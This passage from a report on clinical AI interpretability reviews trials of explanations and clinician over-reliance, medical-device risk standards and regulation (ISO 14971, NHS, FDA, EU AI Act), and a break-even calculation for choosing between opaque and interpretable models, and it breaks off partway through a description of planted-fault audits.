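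The trial also measured appropriate reliance, defined as relying on the model when its estimate is closer to the truth than one's own and not relying on it otherwise. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but again the change was not significant. The trial had ten participants, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Trials that favour explanations

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest favourable result. In it, 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases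 with bleeding.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) adds details from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, and the AI was wrong in 20% of cases. When the advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who is normally right 80% of the time would then be right about 88% of the time. The increase includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it overstates what the annotations contributed.

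An annotation that marks where to look for blood on a scan is useful because a radiologist can check that spot, whether or not the annotation faithfully shows how the model reached its answer. A heatmap that covers a whole lung gives much less specific guidance on where to look.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. That may partly reflect how often the AI was right. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, rejecting 10% of the correct advice causes four mistakes, while accepting 30% of the wrong advice causes three. The balance could be different for the invented sepsis model, because seven out of eight of its alerts are wrong.

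Other favourable results are limited in who benefited or what was tested. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Gaube's team in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. It also describes a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones that compared the image with prototypes. Both kinds of explanation came with AI advice, so the comparison does not show whether either is better than the prediction alone.

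*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, but showed participants only correct advice. In such a study, more persuasive explanations score better, and a display that made people follow the model every time would get the best possible score. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance and recommend testing its effect.

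*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in a pilot study, but that over-reliance on the AI raised safety concerns. The working group behind the paper, which the UK medicines regulator convened, still considers explanations crucial and recommends training the people who use them.

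### When the advice is wrong

A 2026 study of skin disease compared several kinds of explanation for a model's predictions, some of which were wrong. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, while primary care clinicians had the harder task of listing possible skin diseases. Some participants saw only a prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heatmap or reasons written by a language model.

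Written reasons had the largest effect on the public. According to Digital Health Insights, they raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with written reasons and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations made people follow the AI more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. People also found vague written reasons more convincing.

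The clinicians were much harder to mislead, and did best with the prediction alone. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. People deferred more if they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis, which fits this account. But the two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

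Expertise does not always protect people from following wrong AI advice, as Jabbour and colleagues' trial showed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another study, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps. According to the researchers, the radiologists followed wrong advice more often than the field would like to admit. Six readers are too few to establish how common this is, but they were specialists doing their usual work.

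The format of a model's written explanation affects whether doctors follow its wrong suggestions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned radiologists to different explanation formats and collected 2,020 assessments. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

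This result is compatible with the evidence that a language model's reasoning often does not show how it reached its answer, because a radiologist can check each step against the scan without knowing whether the model used it. If one step mentions fluid that is not there, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the conclusion. But an argument for a wrong answer can contain only true statements, and this check would not catch it.

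Changing a model's explanation while keeping its advice the same would show how much clinicians pay attention to the explanation's content, but few trials do this. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did so for 10 cases, keeping the recommended insulin dose but shuffling the reasons for it without telling the clinicians. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with shuffled reasons, being given an explanation reassures them regardless of its content. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but larger trials could use the same design.

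### Who decides that the advice was wrong

Measuring over-reliance requires knowing when the model was wrong, and medical labels are not always reliable. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared the original labels of 50 images with those of an independent panel of radiologists, who disagreed with the original label on 28. If the label is wrong and the AI is right, a person who sensibly agrees with the AI looks over-reliant.

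When the researchers used the panel's judgement and kept only the 27 unambiguous images, over-reliance fell to 7.8%. In every remaining case of over-reliance, a participant had agreed with the AI that nothing was wrong when there was a real abnormality. The AI made no false-positive errors on these images, so participants had none to accept. The 7.8% therefore applies only to this set of images and this model's mistakes.

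The study does not show that other trials have exaggerated over-reliance. Jabbour and colleagues knew their biased model was faulty because they built the fault into it. But researchers who rely on a model's naturally occurring mistakes should report who judged them to be mistakes, and should count missed disease separately from false alarms because the consequences for patients differ.

### Why trust is a poor outcome

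In many studies, researchers ask clinicians whether they trust a model instead of measuring what they decide. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions used. Some are neutral, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?", but others are leading, such as one that asks people to agree that they trust a system because it provides interpretations.

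Clinicians' confidence in a model is good only if the model deserves it. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, a 2026 survey, asked health professionals how confident they would be in an AI's output. For treatment decisions, 64% of cardiologists reported high confidence (above 60 out of 100), rising to 84% if the AI gave a rationale. Among nurses and other allied health staff, the share rose from 54% to 77%. The survey did not measure decisions, and respondents were not given a specific rationale to assess. Their confidence rose at the idea of an explanation, which a faulty model could also provide.

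In the same survey, nearly half of the cardiologists (48%) would accept an AI that was only as accurate as an average clinician. An AI that offered a rationale could therefore win high confidence from many of them without being more accurate than their colleagues.

Explanations also don't affect trust consistently. The sonographers became slightly more confident in their own estimates after seeing explanations, but their trust in the model did not change significantly and, if anything, fell. They also became less comfortable with using such models in practice. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that kidney specialists and obstetricians were more confident with AI assistance, although their accuracy did not significantly improve. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a warning sign, because a confident clinician is less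 likely to order another test or ask for a second opinion.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from the clinical evidence that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. A trial should therefore report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. An average of the two can rise simply because the model in the trial was usually right.

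### The model's record on similar cases

Instead of explaining a prediction, a system can show how often the model has been right about similar people. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 members of the public, who guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers built the aid as follows:

1. They trained a random forest to predict income. It was right 80% of the time.
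2. They labelled each of its predictions on the training data as right or wrong.
3. They trained a decision tree on those labels, which sorted people into groups for whom the forest was more reliable or less reliable.
4. For each new person, they displayed the forest's accuracy in the matching group.

One group of participants had no AI help. The others saw the forest's prediction, either alone or with the forest's overall accuracy, its confidence in that case, or its record on similar people. Everyone made 40 decisions, and the forest was wrong in eight of them.

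Behzad and colleagues found that both the confidence figure and the record on similar people helped participants judge when to follow the AI, though the record helped slightly more. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) present the same results to physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* and say that stating the overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The original paper, however, reports that any information about performance helped, compared with no feedback. The overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so users cannot tell from it which prediction to doubt.

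Gurney and colleagues say the record on similar people was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. This is surprising, because the researchers had chosen those examples so that both the confidence figure and the record were misleadingly high. The record may have been less extreme than the confidence figure, or it may have made participants generally more cautious. Participants did not report understanding the AI any better, so they seem to have made better decisions without an explanation of how it worked.

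The study had no group that saw attributions, so it does not show that a record on similar cases is better than an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison, though it also used non-medical puzzles. People overcame 37.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its predicted probability and 16.2% when they saw written explanations. The differences between the types of help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so this is only weak evidence that a simple number may work better.

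The participants in Behzad and colleagues' study also learned after every decision whether they had been right. A nurse may not find out for days whether a patient had sepsis, and if somebody treats the patient early, the nurse may never find out. The aid might therefore work less well on a ward.

Showing a model's error rate for a patient's age group could still expose some faults that an explanation would miss. At the Boston hospitals, the updated Epic model missed 65% of sepsis cases in patients under 34. Showing this miss rate beside a young patient's low score would give the nurse a good reason not to rely on the score. An attribution would only list the normal readings that had kept the score low. The warning has to appear with low scores as well as with alerts, because a missed case produces no alert.

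Small groups make this difficult. Suppose the invented sepsis model produces 192 alerts per 1,000 patients and 5% of those alerts concern patients recovering from bowel surgery. To estimate the share of correct alerts in that group to within 10 percentage points, a hospital would need about 42 such alerts, which means following roughly 4,400 patients. A broader group would provide more data but resemble the patient less.

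A record of past accuracy would not have revealed the asthma fault either. The pneumonia model's predictions for past patients with asthma matched their actual outcomes, so its record would have reassured a doctor about to send a patient with asthma home.

### Which uses of explanations have support

The evidence for explanations is strongest when engineers already suspect that a model relies on a visible feature in one part of the image, such as a marker or a tag. Even then, they have to change the feature and rerun the model, because heatmaps can highlight things a sound model ignores. The evidence is much weaker for features that affect the whole image, such as blur, and for problems nobody has thought of. Engineers can look for some of these more effectively by training detectors on suspected shortcuts and by comparing error rates between patient groups.

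Explanations most clearly help clinicians accept correct advice. Annotations that show where to look on a scan can do this, particularly on difficult cases, and less experienced readers seem to gain more from explanations than experts do. Step-by-step reasons may also help radiologists avoid some wrong suggestions. But in the one large trial that gave clinicians a systematically biased model, heatmaps showing that the model was relying on the wrong part of the body did not reliably help them avoid its errors. A hospital should not assume that showing its staff an explanation will enable them to catch such a fault.

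## Risk-management standards and what they ask about interpretability

A manufacturer that sells a sepsis model as a medical device has to show regulators that it looked for and dealt with the ways the model could harm patients. Manufacturers usually do this by following ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk management, which covers every kind of device from syringes to software. The standard has no special rule for opaque models, and an explanation matters under it only if it helps someone find a hazard or lower a risk.

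### The sepsis model under ISO 14971

The manufacturer starts with a plan that states what the model is for and how much risk it will accept from each hazard. ISO 14971 requires these limits but does not give figures for them. Suppose the manufacturer accepts at most one death or case of lasting organ damage per 1,000 admissions from any single hazard.

Next, the company lists the hazards and estimates how often each one leads to harm. A common approach is to multiply the chance that a patient ends up in a dangerous situation by the chance that the situation then causes harm. For the invented sepsis model, two of the hazards might look like this:

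| Hazard | Dangerous situations per 1,000 admissions | Chance of serious harm | Serious harms per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score for a patient developing sepsis | 16 missed patients | 1 in 8 | 2.0 |
| Alert for a patient without sepsis | 42 patients given unnecessary antibiotics | 1 in 100 | 0.4 |

The second row assumes that staff give antibiotics after a quarter of the 168 false alarms. A real assessment would also grade the severity of each harm, since most reactions to antibiotics are mild. It would also cover many more hazards, such as a laboratory feed that stops updating.

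The company then compares each risk with its limit. Unnecessary antibiotics are within the limit, but missed patients are not, so the company needs a risk control. Having nurses check every patient at fixed times, as in the earlier example, would halve the risk of missed patients to 1.0 per 1,000, which just meets the limit. The company must also ask whether the control creates new risks, such as taking nurses away from other patients.

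The remaining risks add up to about 1.4 serious harms per 1,000 admissions, and the company has to weigh them against the model's benefit. The model flags 24 patients with sepsis. If one in eight of them would have been seriously harmed without a warning, and staff act on every alert in time, the model prevents three serious harms, and its benefit outweighs the remaining risks. The benefit is much smaller on a ward where nurses would have spotted most of those patients anyway.

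After release, the company has to collect information about how the model performs and reopen the assessment if something changes. Suppose a new laboratory analyser lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to 45%. The model now misses 22 patients per 1,000 instead of 16. Even with the nurses' checks, missed cases lead to about 1.4 serious harms, which is over the limit, so the company must act.

### Safe design first, information last

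ISO 14971 lists three kinds of risk control in order of preference:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or makes it less likely. An engineer could retrain the sepsis model without antibiotic orders, so that it cannot wait for a physician to suspect infection.
2. Protective measures guard against a hazard that remains. The software could refuse to give a score when the latest lactate result is too old.
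3. Information for safety, with training where appropriate, tells users about a risk. The manual could warn that the model misses most cases in young adults.

Information ranks last because it works only if somebody reads it, remembers it and acts on it. An explanation on the nurse's screen counts as information, since it leaves the score unchanged and depends on her to notice a fault. The Michigan trial, in which heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model's errors, supports this low ranking. An explanation could become part of a protective measure if the software acted on it automatically, for example by withholding any score that rested mainly on the patient's length of stay.

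For the manufacturer, the nurses' fixed-time checks also count as information, because it can only ask for them in the instructions. A hospital that makes the checks ward policy and audits them has a much more dependable control.

An interpretable model is harder to classify as a risk control. Choosing one is a design decision, but readability alone does not make a model less likely to cause harm. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective was dangerous until somebody edited the asthma term. Readability made the edit possible, but it was the edit that made the design safe. Explanations that engineers use during development have a similar role. The COVID-19 heatmaps helped identify a hazard, but controlling it would have required better training data or a different model.

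This ranking gives Rudin's supporters a reasonable argument. If two models are equally accurate and engineers can find and remove more faults in the readable one, a company that prefers safe design should choose it. The company would still need evidence that its engineers had removed those faults. If the readable model is less accurate, the ranking does not determine which model to choose, because missing more patients is also a risk.

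### Guidance for machine learning

BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide from 2023, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to *Risk Frameworks Beyond ISO 14971*, an overview by the consultancy Hardian Health, the guide treats risk as beginning when developers choose the data and decide what counts as a correct label, well before anyone uses the model. The choice of a billing code as the sepsis model's label would therefore belong in its risk file.

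The guide also covers explanations, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* by the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. It defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, and says explanations should include the weight of each input where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should justify this and provide other safeguards.

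A points score directly meets the request for weights. An opaque model can meet it with SHAP values, although these are a limited guide to the model's behaviour. On opaque systems, the guide is closer to the safety-case position than to Rudin's, because it accepts such a model if the manufacturer can defend the choice and control the risks in other ways.

The MHRA's report comes from a workshop in March 2025 and is not official policy. Participants wanted the agency to consider separate explainability criteria for different users, and some suggested a standard template for written statements of how a system works. Participants also saw value in comparing several explanation methods, since agreement might indicate reliability, though it can also come from a shared flaw. The report also lists a view from earlier MHRA work that a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a "myth", which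 is too strong because very short models in particular can lose accuracy.

An international guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, followed in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). It excludes devices that use language models or other generative AI, so a manufacturer of a triage chatbot cannot rely on it. CEN (2026), the European standards committee, notes that the guide does not change the requirements of ISO 14971. The British edition, BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, lists explainability, bias and model drift among the risks it covers.

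In the final draft, ISO (2025) stressed that developers should set acceptance criteria at the start of a project rather than the end. This is especially good advice for explanations, because there are hundreds of metrics, and a company that chooses one after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its product look good.

### Hazard logs and safety cases in the NHS

The NHS in England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, which records each hazard with its controls and supporting evidence, and a safety case arguing that the residual risks are acceptable. Both also require monitoring after deployment. A clinical safety officer is accountable for this work.

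Two standards are useful because some hazards depend on the hospital. A manufacturer cannot know whether a ward will copy another hospital's alert threshold or have too few nurses for fixed-time checks, but the hospital can record both hazards in its own hazard log.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to organise a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For the sepsis model, one claim might be that missed cases cause no more than one serious harm per 1,000 admissions. The evidence could be an audit in which fixed-time checks caught half of the dangerous misses. An argument can be the weakest part, as one was in the ventilator safety case. The sepsis model's safety case needs an argument for why an audit of, say, two surgical wards also applies to the rest of the hospital.

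DCB0129 and DCB0160 do not specify how a manufacturer should show that an AI model is interpretable. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) to fill this gap. The framework adds explanations to documents that the standards and related rules already require.

| Stage | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
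| Identifying hazards | Which inputs matter most across all patients | Hazard log |
| Validation | Explanations of individual predictions | Risk-management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | Summary of findings and remaining risks | Safety case |
| Monitoring | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance reports |

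The proposal illustrates these stages with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP values showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers recorded this as a hazard, since the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. They then added training data and retrained the model, and new explanations looked more balanced. The proposal does not report whether the retrained model missed fewer patients. A safety officer would most need to know this, because a model can give lactate a sensible weight and still miss the same patients.

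At the monitoring stage, if nobody has updated the model, a change in its average SHAP values must come from the patients, the data or the explanation method. Such a change could be a useful early warning that a new analyser is reporting different lactate values, because it would be visible before the hospital knew which patients had developed sepsis. But engineers could detect the same problem by monitoring the lactate results directly.

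For language models, attention maps and summaries of written reasoning would count as evidence under ECSF, although neither reliably shows how a model reached its answer.

Nobody had tested ECSF in a working NHS setting when it was proposed in November 2025. The proposal suggests starting with a pilot on lower-risk software, and treats explanations as supporting evidence that cannot replace tests of performance and bias. These limits make ECSF a reasonable candidate for a trial, which would ideally compare the hazards safety teams find with and without the explanations.

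### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
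- It supports a health professional's decision rather than directing it.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and revised on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis is a device, because it gives a specific warning about an urgent decision and the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The same reasoning would apply to an alarm based on a simple points score, so making the sepsis model readable would not exempt it.

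The FDA also treats other similar products differently depending on urgency. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from blood pressure, smoking and a few other inputs, provided the software meets the remaining conditions, but it does regulate software that uses the same inputs to predict such an event in the next 24 hours. The agency notes that people are more prone to over-reliance when they have to act quickly.

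For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from, and how well it performed. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary, but they are not binding, and developers can use other methods to meet the legal condition.

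One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the decision it supports is not urgent. The software still fails the fourth condition because the developer does not say clearly which information it takes from the patient's record, gives too little detail about the data, and does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

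An attribution could supply those variables, but the clinician would also need to know whether it was faithful. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation but not whether it is correct. Software that meets all four conditions is exempt from device regulation, so a persuasive but unfaithful explanation could help a product avoid that regulation by making it look easy to review.

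The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA have published joint transparency principles for machine-learning products that are medical devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should consider who needs information, what they need, and when and where to provide it. The information should include the model's logic when that is available, so an opaque model can still meet the principles.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

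The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. Three of its articles matter most here.

Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. Its order of preference closely follows ISO 14971: remove or reduce risks through design, then control those that remain, then provide information and training.

Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. For the sepsis model, the deployer is the hospital. The article does not define how transparent is sufficient, and it refers to interpreting the output rather than the model's inner workings. A nurse might interpret a score of 15% correctly without knowing how the model worked, if she knew that it was well calibrated and how often it missed patients like hers. A stricter regulator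 could argue that she also needs to know which inputs produced the score.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the danger of over-reliance, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require a particular kind of explanation.

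These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them and set separate dates for two groups of systems.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those in uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those covered by product-safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

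The date for medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment is therefore 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, these are the great majority of AI devices, and only a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside this category. Industry associations wanted the Act's requirements to reach medical devices only through the existing device laws, but the amendment made that change for machinery and not for medical devices.

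Emergency triage systems may be an exception, because the Act also lists them as high-risk uses. Under the amendment, a system in both groups should follow the conformity procedure for its product type. The amendment does not make clear which date applies, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for December 2027.

If a manufacturer puts a system such as a sepsis model on the market before the deadline, the high-risk duties apply only if it later makes significant changes to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public hospitals. Existing medical-device law applies in the meantime.

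The requirements could also change before 2028. The Commission can now limit duties under the Act that duplicate equally protective requirements in device law, and it must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplication. Taylor Wessing says a proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

### No number for explanation quality

None of these rules sets a minimum score for faithfulness, stability or any other property of an explanation. ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable, and the 2026 guide does not change the standard's requirements, so it cannot impose a score. The MHRA's account of BS/AAMI 34971 mentions input weights and safeguards but no threshold. The FDA describes what information clinicians should receive, but not how accurate an explanation of the model must be.

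The AI Act comes closest to requiring a threshold for interpretability. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. A developer could include a faithfulness metric among these, but the Act does not require one or suggest a value. Lago and colleagues' scorecard for medical images likewise leaves developers to justify their own minimum scores.

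The rules also give no method for trading explanation quality against accuracy. For example, they don't specify whether a hospital should accept an AUROC 0.02 lower in return for an interpretable model. ISO 14971 does provide a common unit, since both a missed patient and an undetected fault can be expressed as a probability of harm. But somebody still has to estimate how much an interpretable model or an explanation changes that probability.

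A universal threshold would be premature because faithfulness scores are hard to compare across models. A required score of 0.7, for example, could reject a good explanation of one model and accept a poor explanation of another. Regulators could more usefully require developers to name the hazard that an explanation is supposed to control, choose a test before seeing the results, and report how often people caught the fault with and without the explanation.

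## How to weigh interpretability, accuracy and risk in one decision

Regulators give no rule for trading interpretability against accuracy, so a hospital choosing between two models has to make that trade itself. Two published proposals, a diagram of the qualities that make a model safe and a formula for weighing harms against benefits, could help it list what to consider, but their arithmetic can mislead. It is safer to estimate how many patients each model would fail, including through faults that nobody has found yet.

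### Safety as the area of a hexagon

Jia and colleagues picture safety as a hexagon whose axes are performance, data management, the human-machine interface, robustness, explainability, and other safety controls, such as a list of words that trigger an emergency response in an online triage service. A better score on an axis puts a point further from the centre. They suggest reading the area enclosed by joining the points as a "heuristic evaluation of safety".

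The diagram is a good reply to people who call neural networks unsafe simply because they are opaque, since explainability is only one of the six axes. But the area depends on the order in which someone draws the axes. If the scores are r₁ to r₆, each neighbouring pair forms a triangle with the centre, and the total area is

A = (√3/4) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₆ + r₆r₁)

On a six-axis radar chart, scores of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 enclose a third of the full hexagon. Reordering the axes so that the same scores read 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 reduces the area to zero, because the area depends on the products of adjacent scores and each product is now zero. The system itself is the same.

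Changing the order of the axes can reverse a ranking even when the scores are less extreme. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on three axes and 0.3 on the other three, while model B scores 0.6 on all six. If A's high scores are next to each other, A covers 39% of the hexagon and B covers 36%. If A's high and low scores alternate, A covers only 27%. *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators* warns about the same kind of reversal, and *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* also argues against turning such an area into a single score.

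Agreeing on a fixed order for the axes would not solve the problem. A system with perfect scores on five axes and zero for data management would still cover two-thirds of the hexagon, but a hospital should not accept worthless training data because the screen is well designed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list of axes is incomplete and that several axes have no agreed measure. They hope to develop the diagram into a more formal tool for comparing systems, but it would be more useful as a checklist, with no area to compare.

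### Multiplying by uncertainty

Allen and colleagues, who sort AI systems into minimal, moderate and high risk, base the sorting on a formula:

risk = probability × nature × uncertainty

The same formula gives the expected benefit. "Nature" means how bad or good an outcome is. The suggested ratings start from how a reasonable person would rate each outcome, with death as the worst, and are then adjusted after focus groups with patients and the public. Uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, which runs from 0 to 1.

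Dividing by confidence is cautious for harms, because a poorly understood harm counts for more, but it is incautious for benefits for the same reason. The invented sepsis model prevents three serious harms per 1,000 admissions. The table shows its expected benefit under the formula and under a corrected version that multiplies by confidence.

| Confidence in the benefit | Benefit under the formula | Benefit multiplied by confidence |
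|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 0.3 |

A vendor could make its product look nine times as beneficial under the published formula by having worse evidence. Allen and colleagues can't have intended this, since they ask for more caution where evidence is weak and want clinicians to discuss the results. But a hospital that put the formula into a spreadsheet would favour untested products.

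The corrected version at least changes the result in the right direction, but it is unclear what a confidence of 0.5 means or why it should halve a benefit. A hospital could instead make a low and a high estimate of each harm and benefit, and check whether the decision changes between them.

If it remains unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks, Allen and colleagues say the hospital should consult a wide range of experts. It should reject the system if they agree that it should not be used, and consider using it if they reasonably disagree. The decision therefore depends a lot on which experts the hospital consults.

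Neither proposal estimates how much interpretability changes the chance of harm. The hexagon counts explainability in a model's favor whether or not it prevents injuries, and the formula omits explainability.

### A break-even calculation

In this invented example, a hospital compares an opaque model with an interpretable one on 10,000 patients. The opaque model misses 100 cases, the interpretable one misses 120, and both raise the same number of false alarms.

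Either model might also have a hidden fault, such as a shortcut that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. Call the probability of such a fault p. If it stays in the model, it causes another 200 missed cases. Before the hospital uses either model, engineers and clinicians review it and repair any fault they find. They would find this one with probability 0.3 in the opaque model and 0.8 in the interpretable one. The expected numbers of missed cases are then

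opaque: 100 + p × 0.7 × 200 = 100 + 140p

interpretable: 120 + p × 0.2 × 200 = 120 + 40p

| Probability of a hidden fault | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 114 | 124 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 142 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 140 |

The interpretable model is better if p is greater than 0.2. In general, the break-even probability is

p* = extra misses ÷ [ misses caused by the fault × (d₁ − d₀) ]

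where d₁ and d₀ are the chances of finding the fault in the interpretable and the opaque model.

The hospital can't know p, the chance of a serious fault, exactly, but it only has to judge whether p is above or below the break-even value. A committee that can't agree whether p is 30% or 50% might easily agree that it is more than 20%.

Two models can miss the same number of cases on average but carry different risks. At p = 0.2, both models miss an average of 128 cases, but the opaque one has a 14% chance of going into use with the fault and missing 300, while the interpretable one has a 4% chance of missing 320. A hospital that especially wants to avoid a disaster would choose the interpretable model.

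The calculation assumes that both models are equally likely to have a fault, although a more flexible model may pick up more dangerous patterns. It also assumes that repairs work, that reviewers never reject a sound model, and that staff respond equally well to both models. If staff ignore more alerts from the opaque model, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard expect, the hospital should count ignored cases along with missed ones.

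### How the answer changes

The break-even value is sensitive to most of the inputs. Each row below makes one change to the original example, except the second-to-last, which builds on the row above it.

| Change | Interpretable model is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| It misses 3 extra cases instead of 20 | 3% |
| The fault causes 400 misses instead of 200 | 10% |
| Monitoring stops the fault after a quarter of the patients | 80% |
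| Outside testing raises detection in the opaque model to 0.7 | Never |
| The same outside testing is also used on the interpretable model | 47% |
| Review finds faults equally well in both models | Never |

An AUROC gap of 0.004 would mean about three extra missed cases per 10,000 patients for the hypothetical sepsis model. With a gap that small, even a slight chance of a hidden fault justifies choosing the interpretable model, as long as its interpretability actually helps people find more faults.

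Good monitoring can partly replace interpretability. If the hospital notices the fault after 2,500 patients and stops using the model, the fault causes only 50 misses, so finding it in advance is worth less.

Outside testing, on patients from other hospitals, has a similar effect. If it raises the opaque model's detection rate to 0.7, the expected misses are 100 + 60p for the opaque model and 120 + 40p for the interpretable one. These are equal only when a fault is certain, so the interpretable model is never better. However, this assumes that outside testing finds no further faults in the interpretable model, and a fair comparison would give both models the same tests. To raise detection from 0.3 to 0.7, the tests must catch four-sevenths of the faults that reviewers overlooked. If they do the same for the interpretable model, its detection rate rises from 0.8 to about 0.91, and it is better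 whenever p exceeds 47%.

If review finds faults equally well in both models, accuracy decides, and being able to read a model is worth nothing in this calculation.

A very large gap in accuracy can also settle the choice. Jia and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.923 for their ventilator network and 0.827 for logistic regression. If scores follow the same bell curves as in the sepsis calculation, then at a false-alarm rate of 17.5% the network catches 86% of cases and the regression 65%. If the chance of detecting a fault is 0.3 in the network and 0.8 in the regression, even a fault that was certain to exist would have to make the models miss another 41% of all cases before the regression was the better choice. The real gap may be smaller than the reported one, so the first step would be to recalculate the AUROCs.

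### Measuring detection with planted faults

The detection rates of 0.3 and 0.8 matter a great deal, so a hospital should measure them rather than guess. It can plant known faults in copies of each model and count how many the reviewers find.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They used records from 19,435 patients in a large international trial and trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes. Two kinds were readable (logistic regression and explainable boosting machines) and two were opaque (boosted trees and neural networks). They kept the eight original models and made 24 faulty copies, each with one of three kinds of flaw:

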